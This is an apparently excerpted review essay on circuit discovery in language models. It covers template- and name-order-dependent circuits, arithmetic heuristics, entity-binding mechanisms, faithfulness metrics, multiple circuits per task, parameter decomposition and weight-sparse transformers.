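Wu and colleagues found a much sharper division. They used their search method, CEAP, to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement, written from many templates. They then compared the circuits at a size where the average unfaithfulness was below 0.2. The templates formed two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

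Noise alone can't produce this pattern, because random errors in the search would also reduce the overlap within each group. CEAP's circuits are also at least as stable as EAP-IG's when the search data change.

But the difference may partly come from the corrupted prompts. In some templates, the corrupted prompt changes the last word, as when "The teachers the parent" becomes "The teachers the parents", so the information about singular or plural is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. In others, it changes only an earlier noun, and attention heads have to carry the information to that position. A search detects only edges whose signals differ between the original and corrupted prompts, so it could return different parts of one mechanism in the two cases. If the two groups follow this division, the near-zero overlap shows that the prompts test different steps, but the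 model may still have only one way of doing agreement.

Wu and colleagues also swapped two prompts' circuits, which had an overlap of 0.13. The table shows how strongly the model or circuit favoured the right kind of verb, measured as a difference in probability.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
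| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

They interpret the −0.22 as a circuit that pushes the model in the wrong direction, which may be too strong. An empty circuit gives the model's output on the corrupted prompt, and "The teachers the parents" should favour plural verbs. Without the score for that prompt, −0.22 could mean only that the borrowed circuit carried no useful information. The transfer in the other direction preserved most of the effect, so two circuits with little in common can still produce similar results on a given prompt.

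The researchers also found template-dependent circuits for IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M as well as GPT-2 small. They also tested transformers trained to have few non-zero weights, a constraint that might have forced the templates to share a circuit. In a task about closing quotation marks, the average overlap between templates was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model with a similar test loss. In a task about Python's "else" and "elif", it was 0.39 in both.

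Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. That would follow if every new template needed a new circuit, but a small number of circuits might cover many templates. In their agreement dataset, 15 sentence patterns, each in a singular and a plural version, formed only two groups.

### Name order and wording in IOI

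Evidence that does not depend on corrupted prompts comes from Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method, ACC++, asks why each attention head attends where it does, and builds a circuit from one ordinary run of the model:

1. Start with the components that directly affect the logit of the right name.
2. For each attention head among them, split the residual stream it reads into the outputs of earlier components, and split each output further along the directions to which the head's weights respond.
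3. Remove the pieces that contribute most to the head's attention until it falls below a threshold. The removed pieces, called signals, become edges of the circuit.
4. Repeat the procedure for the heads that wrote those signals, until no more remain.

The researchers wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of two name orders and 15 wordings. They traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by their Jaccard distance (1 minus the overlap).

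GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clusters, one for each name order, with no clear division by wording. Pythia-160M's formed many smaller clusters, based on wording rather than name order. Gemma-2 2B's circuits did not divide cleanly by either property. Rai and colleagues' clustering also separated most of the prompts by name order in GPT-2 small, but not in Llama or Qwen.

Franco and colleagues then compared one typical circuit from each of GPT-2 small's two clusters. Both circuits contain the same name mover head, but it receives different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right name is "Kelly", the second of the pair. Four heads add a signal to "Kelly" that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", which is part of why the name mover attends to "Kelly". In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house,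 Daniel gave a snack to", the right name is "Justin", the first of the pair, so the same signal would favour the wrong person. The name mover instead relies on more general signals about parallel structure.

These signals could explain the one-way transfer between name orders. When the giver comes first, the model may use the "second item" signal in addition to a more general mechanism. A circuit found on those prompts would then contain both and work on either order. A circuit found on the other prompts would lack the signal and recover only part of the behaviour when the giver comes first. Nobody has tested this by removing the signal and measuring the transfer again.

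The clusters in Pythia probably reflect smaller differences. The researchers compared a prompt about two people "working at the store" with one about two people "commuting to the station". Most heads played the same role in both circuits. One difference was that a head also attended from the second "to" in the commuting prompt, perhaps because the word appears twice there. The two prompts seem to use slightly different versions of the same mechanism.

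Franco and colleagues found a similar result across translations when they traced IOI circuits in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits used mostly the same heads and MLPs in every language, but they clustered first by name order, and then by language because some signals were language-specific.

The tracing doesn't explain why an MLP produces a signal, and its threshold for attention rests on a rule of thumb. Language models wrote the descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test of whether the description fitted. The "second item" explanation depends on these descriptions, but the division by name order does not.

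### Arithmetic as a collection of heuristics

Researchers have described the mechanism for arithmetic down to single neurons. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports a circuit in Llama-3 8B with an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model compute the answer.

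Inside those MLPs, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern. For example, one neuron is active on the prompt "226 − 68 =" because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the numbers or the result. Each adds a little to the logit of 158, and together they make it the top answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to a single algorithm like the column subtraction taught in schools.

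About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. They counted a match when the prompts that most strongly activated a neuron overlapped sufficiently with the prompts the heuristic should cover. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator were unique to that operator.

Whether arithmetic uses one mechanism or many depends on the level of detail. Two subtractions with very different results activate different neurons in the same MLPs, so a graph that treats each MLP as one node cannot show the difference. This may be why Rai and colleagues found no addition pairs that failed both ways, even though they cite the bag of heuristics as an example of several mechanisms within one task.

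### Three ways to look up an item in a list

In entity binding, several mechanisms can contribute to the same answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, separated three of them with pairs of prompts like these:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

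The right answers are "tea" and "pie". The researchers ran the model on the first prompt, but replaced the residual stream at the last token with its value from the second prompt. They did this at a layer where the model had computed what to look up but had not yet retrieved it. Each mechanism then predicts a different answer.

| Mechanism | What the model looks up | Answer after the replacement |
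|---|---|---|
| Positional | The item in the second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The item paired with Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The item "pie" itself, through a direct pointer | Pie |

"Pie" could also appear because the replaced activation already contained the answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a separate experiment to confirm the reflexive mechanism.

When the list had 20 groups of three items, the positional mechanism dominated for the first and last places but accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2 2B's answers in the middle. The positional signal there is blurred across neighbouring places, and the model relies more on the other two mechanisms. The pattern held across nine models. A simulation that combined all three mechanisms produced next-token probabilities that were, on average, 95% similar to the model's.

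Even if every prompt used all three mechanisms, a circuit's score could drop when their proportions change, because a circuit found where one mechanism dominates may omit edges that another depends on. Sorting prompts into separate groups would not fully solve this problem, because the proportions change gradually along the list.

However, this account doesn't easily explain the drop to 0.27 in Qwen. If the first and last places both depend mainly on position, a circuit for the first should transfer best to the last and worst to the middle. But Rai and colleagues found that the circuit for the first object scored between 0.68 and 0.89 on the second to seventh objects and failed only on the eighth. Their lists were shorter, which may change the mixture. Or the model may use different edges to find the start and the end of a list, even though both can be described in terms of position.

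## Tasks defined by people and tasks defined by the model

If prompts that people group under one task can depend on different mechanisms, researchers who begin by choosing a task may be starting in the wrong place. Sharkey and colleagues make this argument in four steps:

1. Researchers define a circuit relative to a task.
2. People choose the task.
3. The model may group prompts differently.
4. Choosing a task first may therefore fail to recover how the model works.

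The argument draws on a distinction between two ways of studying a network. Reverse engineering divides the network into parts and works out what each part does. Concept-based interpretability starts with a human concept and looks for the parts that correspond to it. Circuit discovery is meant to be reverse engineering, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that its first step is concept-based. They have a similar concern about probes, small classifiers that researchers train to detect a concept in a model's activations, because a probe can find only a concept that someone has already thought of.

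### Objections to each step

Researchers can define a circuit for a single prompt instead of a whole task. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, allows a circuit to belong to "a specific task or prompt", and Wu and Barez search for circuits that explain a single answer. A person still has to choose what to compare the answer with. Comparing "Mary" with "John" gives a circuit for choosing between two names, while comparing it with "them" would give a circuit for producing a name at all.

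Researchers can also reasonably choose the task themselves, as long as they leave open how many mechanisms perform it. Someone who wants to know how a model adds has to study addition, but it is a mistake to assume that one mechanism does all of it. Rai and colleagues call this assumption an "unstated hypothesis" of the usual method.

Some evidence suggests that models group prompts differently from people. GPT-2 small, for example, uses different signals for the two name orders in IOI. But Sharkey and colleagues cite the spread in single-prompt faithfulness, which could also have other causes, such as weak preferences in the model or edges that the search missed. Human categories can be too narrow as well as too broad. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some of the heads that checked a sum also helped to judge whether a banana is yellow.

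How useful an average faithfulness score is depends on what a researcher wants to know. Suppose a model uses one mechanism on 90% of a dataset and another on the rest, and a circuit fully reproduces the first mechanism but none of the second. If the model's behaviour is equally strong on every prompt, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. That score accurately summarises how the model usually handles this dataset, and it is suited to predicting the average effect of disabling everything outside the circuit. But the circuit cannot explain an answer that came from the second mechanism, and the score would be a poor guide to a new dataset. If the second mechanism handled 60% of the new prompts, the same circuit would score 0.4.

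### Whether circuits are specific to their tasks

If tasks defined by people matched divisions within the model, the circuit for a task should recur across the task's prompts and matter more to that task than to others. Michael Li and Nishant Subramani tested both properties in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with two to four billion parameters and six tasks: IOI, addition, Boolean logic, picking a colour from a list, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge.

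For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every unit and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit, $S$, contains every unit that appears in at least half of the prompts' circuits. If $C_i$ is the circuit for prompt $i$ and $n$ is the number of prompts, then

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

This is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set a task's circuit to zero and recorded how much the model's accuracy on that task fell on 200 other prompts. They then subtracted the average fall on the same task when they zeroed the other five tasks' circuits instead. A difference of zero means that zeroing a task's own circuit lowers accuracy on that task no more, on average, than zeroing another task's circuit.

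They did this for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and for single MLP neurons. They scored the units with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves total attribution from layer to layer.

| Unit | Scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
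| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are therefore consistent but hardly specific, and neuron circuits are the opposite. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they used mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

The small number of components partly explains the component result. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so each prompt's circuit contains about 23 of them. EAP-IG's circuits for the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks (93.5% and 98.5%), and Gemma 2 2B has only 26 such blocks. A circuit that includes most of a model's MLP blocks will look much the same for every prompt, and removing it will damage performance on almost any task.

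Shared neurons can be important even when reuse is low. In a model with 229,376 neurons, each prompt's circuit has about 22,900, of which about 900 would be shared at a reuse of 3.9%. Relative to the model's original accuracy, ablating the shared neurons caused a drop about 51 points larger than ablating the same number of random neurons. IOI was an exception, since ablating its neuron circuit made no difference to accuracy. That fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which attention heads perform most of the computation.

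### Whether the task or the unit is at fault

The tasks and prompts were the same at both levels, so the reversal must come from the choice of unit. A whole MLP block does too many things to belong to one task. This doesn't clear the task definitions, because neuron circuits may vary between prompts for several reasons:

- The task may include several mechanisms. In arithmetic, for example, different neurons respond to different ranges of results.
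- The model may spread one feature over many neurons, so that a slightly different set makes the top 10% each time.
- Scores from a single prompt are noisy.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by regrouping the prompts. If neuron reuse rose sharply within groups that the model seems to process similarly, and the increase held on new prompts, the cause would be the way people defined the task. If reuse stayed low in every grouping, the cause would more likely be the unit or the scoring.

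In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder features, which are supposed to be better units than neurons, did not solve the problem. They were only slightly more consistent than neurons and about as specific. Their average gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons.

The scoring method also strongly affects which circuit is found. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did, so it is risky to infer the model's own tasks from one method's circuits.

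Li and Subramani suggest that models may develop general operations and reuse them, so overlap between tasks may not be a fault. They cite work that found 78% of the IOI circuit's attention heads in a circuit for a task about coloured objects. *S^3martCirc* (2026) also describes a small set of roles, such as attending to the previous token or moving information to the output, that recur in circuits for different tasks. On this view, a model divides naturally into operations smaller than a task.

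But different tasks can use the same component for different operations. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the token that marks the start of the text. The model might need such components for any task, whatever algorithm it uses.

### Several circuits for one task

Li and Subramani's comparison of methods raises the question of whether a task has one correct circuit at all. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that perform the same task with as few edges in common as possible. They used DiscoGP, a method that learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. Its circuits have to work with every other edge set to zero. After each search, they added a penalty for choosing the same edges again:

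$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_o \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

The first three terms reward circuits that do the task, contain few edges, and leave the rest of the model unable to do the task. In the last term, $E$ is the set of all edges, $R$ is the set already found, and $\sigma(l_e)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the search currently favours keeping edge $e$. The $\lambda$ values set the weight of each term.

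For IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Pairs of circuits for other tasks, including grammar and docstrings, overlapped by 4% to 11%.

The IOI circuits share about twice as many edges as random sets of the same sizes would, although Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance. Two such random sets would share only about 46 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. When the researchers searched 20 times, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, while 20 random sets of that size would almost never have even one edge in common.

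They also conclude that the circuits are alternative mechanisms, all active when the model runs normally. Their own completeness test casts doubt on this. When they removed the first IOI circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance level, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. The second circuit therefore can't take over when the first is gone, either because it depends on the 96 shared edges or because the rest of the model interferes with it. The experiment shows that the second set of edges can do the task in isolation, but it doesn't show that the model uses them that way.

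#### A circuit with three edges

On their own, the 11 shared edges gave the right name more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues then looked for the smallest part that still worked, and found three edges with an accuracy of 86.7%. These edges run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of one attention head (head 7 in layer 10, counting from 0), and from that head to the output.

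The head is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which lower the score of names they attend to. This may explain why the circuit succeeds. With no edges to determine its attention, the head attends equally to every position. The giver's name appears twice and the other name once, so the head lowers the giver's score more. If this explanation is right, the circuit solves IOI by counting names, while in the full model the same head lowers the score of the right answer. A circuit can therefore be accurate on a task without showing how the model does it.

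When Chen and colleagues split the prompts by name order and searched on each half, they found accurate, sparse circuits that used none of the three edges. Before the split, the edges had seemed essential, because the other IOI circuits averaged only 52.3% accuracy without them and new searches that excluded them could not get above 80%.

They take this as evidence that no edge is indispensable. But splitting the data also makes the task easier. If the giver always comes first, the right answer is always the second name, and a circuit can score perfectly by copying the name in that position, without detecting which name appears twice. The result is better evidence that which edges are essential depends on how the task is defined.

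#### How strict the test is

The number of possible circuits also depends on how much of the model's behaviour they must reproduce. Chen and colleagues searched repeatedly with Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep. When the circuits only had to choose the right answer, the lowest overlap between any two was 0.06 for IOI and 0.11 for docstrings. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every token, the lowest overlap was 0.34 for both tasks, so the stricter test ruled out some alternatives but still left more than one circuit.

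Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem. If two sets of edges with little overlap contribute almost the same amounts to the model's logits, and the model always prefers its answer by a clear margin, then both sets give that answer. The researchers assume that two such sets exist, and argue that they should because the number of possible sets grows so quickly with the size of the model. They also assume that the effects of edges simply add up, which is a strong assumption for circuits that leave out about 96% of the edges.

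### Faithful on a dataset but not on every subset

In the same appendix, Chen and colleagues remark that a circuit that is faithful on a dataset is also faithful on any subset of it, "up to the same tolerance". This is false under their definition, which counts a circuit as faithful if its average accuracy is at most $\varepsilon$ below the model's.

Suppose the model answers all of 1,000 prompts correctly and the circuit answers 990 correctly. With a tolerance of 1%, the circuit is faithful on the dataset, but its accuracy is zero on the subset of ten prompts it gets wrong.

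More generally, if a subset makes up a share $p$ of the prompts and the circuit does no better than the model on the rest, the loss on the subset can be as large as $\varepsilon / p$ (up to a maximum of 1). With a tolerance of 1%, the loss on a tenth of the prompts can be 10 percentage points. If the circuit does better than the model elsewhere, the loss on the subset can be even larger. Zhang and colleagues found such a subset for the published IOI circuit, which matches GPT-2 small on nearly all prompts but on few of those the model gets wrong.

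The remark would be true if the tolerance applied to every prompt, and the theorem makes an assumption of this kind. If the model's top logit leads by at least $\gamma$ on every prompt, and the circuit changes each logit by at most $\delta$, then the circuit's lead is at least $\gamma - 2\delta$. If $\delta < \gamma/2$, the answer stays the same on every prompt and therefore on every subset. But an average score cannot establish this, and GPT-2 small has near-ties on IOI, so no useful margin holds for every prompt.

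A high average faithfulness score on a task defined by people is therefore weak evidence that the circuit is faithful on any smaller group of prompts within that task, including groups that the model may treat differently.

### Defining a task by its circuit

Wu and colleagues propose defining a task by the circuit the model uses, as "the collection of samples that engage the same circuit". They informally describe the ordinary notion of a task as a set of prompts that a person could solve with one algorithm. Under the proposed definition, IOI would be two tasks if the model used different circuits for the two name orders.

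The definition is circular if finding the circuit requires a task. Researchers can avoid this by finding a circuit for each prompt separately and then grouping the prompts. But they also need a rule for when two circuits are the same, and a simple threshold on overlap doesn't provide one. Take three prompts with these circuits:

- Prompt A: edges 1, 2, 3 and 4
- Prompt B: edges 2, 3, 4 and 5
- Prompt C: edges 3, 4, 5 and 6

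The overlap is 0.6 between prompts A and B, 0.6 between B and C, and 0.33 between A and C. With a threshold of 0.5, B belongs with both A and C, but A and C don't belong together. A clustering algorithm would force the prompts into groups, but the groups would depend on the algorithm and its settings. Testing whether circuits transfer has a related problem, because many of the transfers that Rai and colleagues tested worked in only one direction.

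The number of tasks also depends on the size of the circuits. All prompts belong to one task if each circuit contains the whole model, but small differences can put almost every prompt in its own task if each circuit contains only a few edges. Li and Subramani's results show that the choice of unit matters too. Addition and science questions would have much in common if we compared whole components, while even two sums might have little in common if we compared neurons. And if the same prompts can have 20 accurate circuits, as Chen and colleagues found, someone has to decide which of them the model "engages".

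Wu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no principled way yet to tell which templates engage the same circuit. Their definition is still useful as a hypothesis about a particular grouping, if researchers test it on something they did not use to form the groups. For example, changing a circuit found on some prompts should have the same effect on other prompts in the group, but not on prompts outside it. The grouping should also stay roughly the same when researchers change the search method or the circuit size. Some behaviour may not divide into groups at all. In the entity-binding experiments, for example, the proportions of three mechanisms changed gradually along a list.

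### Explaining prompts one at a time

Another option is to explain single prompts instead of tasks, using attribution graphs or a search such as best-of-N. This avoids assuming that different prompts share a mechanism, but researchers also have to combine the explanations into a more general one.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and six others, gives an extreme example of how this can fail. Someone could invent a separate set of weights for every prompt that reproduces the model's output on that prompt, and call each set the mechanism for its prompt. Each explanation would be perfectly faithful, but the collection would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the model works and can't predict its output on a new prompt.

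To rule this out, Bushnaq and colleagues require explanations to combine. If $S_1$ is the set of parts that explains prompt $x_1$, and $S_2$ the set that explains $x_2$, then a model with both sets should still give the right output on each:

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_2)$$

Ordinary circuits don't guarantee this, since adding edges can make a circuit worse on a given prompt, as Wu and colleagues found.

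### Dividing the model without naming tasks

Sharkey and colleagues suggested learning the division into tasks from the model. The most developed attempt at something like this is parameter decomposition, which divides the model's weights instead of its prompts. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the parts should add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each part should be simple. Work on this method focused mainly on toy models. Its successor, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), is the first to decompose a full language model, although a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters.

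VPD works in four steps:

1. Write each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces, $W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$. Each piece responds to one direction in its input, $v_c$, and writes to one direction in its output, $u_c$.
2. Train a second network to estimate how important each piece is at each token, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential).
3. Turn unimportant pieces down or off in many combinations, some random and some chosen by an adversary to do as much damage as possible. Train the pieces and the importance estimates so that the model's output changes little.
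4. Penalise the use of many pieces, so that each token needs only a few.

The third step is stricter than the usual test of a circuit, which switches off everything outside the circuit at once. If two components push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, a circuit can leave out both and still match the model, although removing only one would change the answer. VPD counts both as important. The circuits in Chen and colleagues' experiments only had to work with all other edges set to zero, so a test like VPD's might reject some of them.

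Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD on ordinary text without specifying any tasks. It used about 10,000 pieces overall and an average of 205 per token. Many were active on recognisable kinds of text. Some, for example, responded to the first character of an emoticon such as ":)", and editing one of these could make the model complete emoticons with a surprised face.

The decomposition is far from exact. When only the important pieces stayed on, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached with 8% to 12% of its training compute. The adversary could also still change the model's output greatly by altering only pieces that VPD had classified as unimportant. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320.

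Complete robustness may not be the right goal, since an adversary can add up tiny, irrelevant effects until they change the output. But Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how robust explanations must be to be combined, or whether VPD's are robust enough. They describe VPD as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but these results don't show that it would work as well on a model thousands of times larger.

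The researchers also used tasks defined by people, but they chose them after dividing the model into pieces, so the choice could not affect what the pieces were. To explain how the pieces work together, they picked two behaviours, choosing a gendered pronoun and closing a bracket, and traced them by hand on a few prompts.

Researchers can also group text by how a model learned it. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) describes a method called POLCA, which splits the change in each token's loss among different directions in which the model's parameters moved during training. It then groups tokens whose losses changed in similar ways. Grouping by the ordinary loss found only one fairly simple skill, continuing a noun made up of several tokens. POLCA found a similar skill and others, including some whose sudden improvement did not show in the ordinary loss. POLCA needs no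 task labels, but because it groups text by when and how the model improved on it, two mechanisms that developed together could end up in the same group. Researchers would still have to check the groups against the finished model.

### Training models with simpler circuits

Researchers could also train models whose circuits are easier to match to human tasks, instead of adapting the tasks to the models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each part connects to few others. Averaged over their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary, dense models with a similar training loss. The circuits could do the tasks without the rest of the model, and removing them severely damaged performance.

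A small circuit that does a task may not be the one the model uses. In a later replication with models trained on simple stories, sparse models again had smaller circuits on most tasks tested, but several results cast doubt on whether the search had found the mechanisms the models actually use.

One test compared a real task with a nonsense one. The real task was to continue sentences such as "when Rita laughed," with "she" after a woman's name and "he" after a man's. In the nonsense task, the right continuation was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the nonsense task with over 95% accuracy, while the circuit for the real task had about 10 nodes. Nothing would have led the model to learn the nonsense rule, so the search must have created the behaviour through its choice of what to remove.

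Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. Every sentence used for the search paired a man's name with a woman's, so a circuit could succeed either by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name or by choosing the one that doesn't match the second. These rules give different answers when both people are men or both are women. On those sentences, the model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, counting only "him" and "her", so it could not have been relying on the second rule alone. Yet many of 100 repeated searches, 77 of which found circuits with a low loss, returned a circuit that used only the second rule.

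These failures are stronger evidence against the search than against sparse training. The replication also set removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their means. Using zeros gave smaller circuits, but they might have been more faithful with means.

A task may have more than one circuit even if each of its templates has a faithful one. Wu and colleagues compared Gao and colleagues' models at different levels of sparsity and found that the circuits for different templates of a task overlapped more in models with fewer non-zero weights. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose, to about the level found between templates of the quotation-mark task, so the sparser models may have been using the same neurons for more unrelated purposes. Wu and colleagues found no clear sign that these models had replaced several algorithms with one.

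They still consider one circuit per task a worthwhile aim, because a model that needs separate algorithms for different wordings has not learned a shorter, more general solution. This is plausible for IOI, where one rule covers every template, but less convincing for arithmetic, where a collection of heuristics might work better in a transformer than the method taught in schools.

An explanation of a specially trained model also may not apply to the models people use. Gao and colleagues try to connect the two with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the activations of an existing dense model and those of a sparse model trained alongside it. They train the pair so that text prediction still works when some layers come from one model and some from the other. This shows that the two models can exchange information, but they could still compute it differently between bridges.
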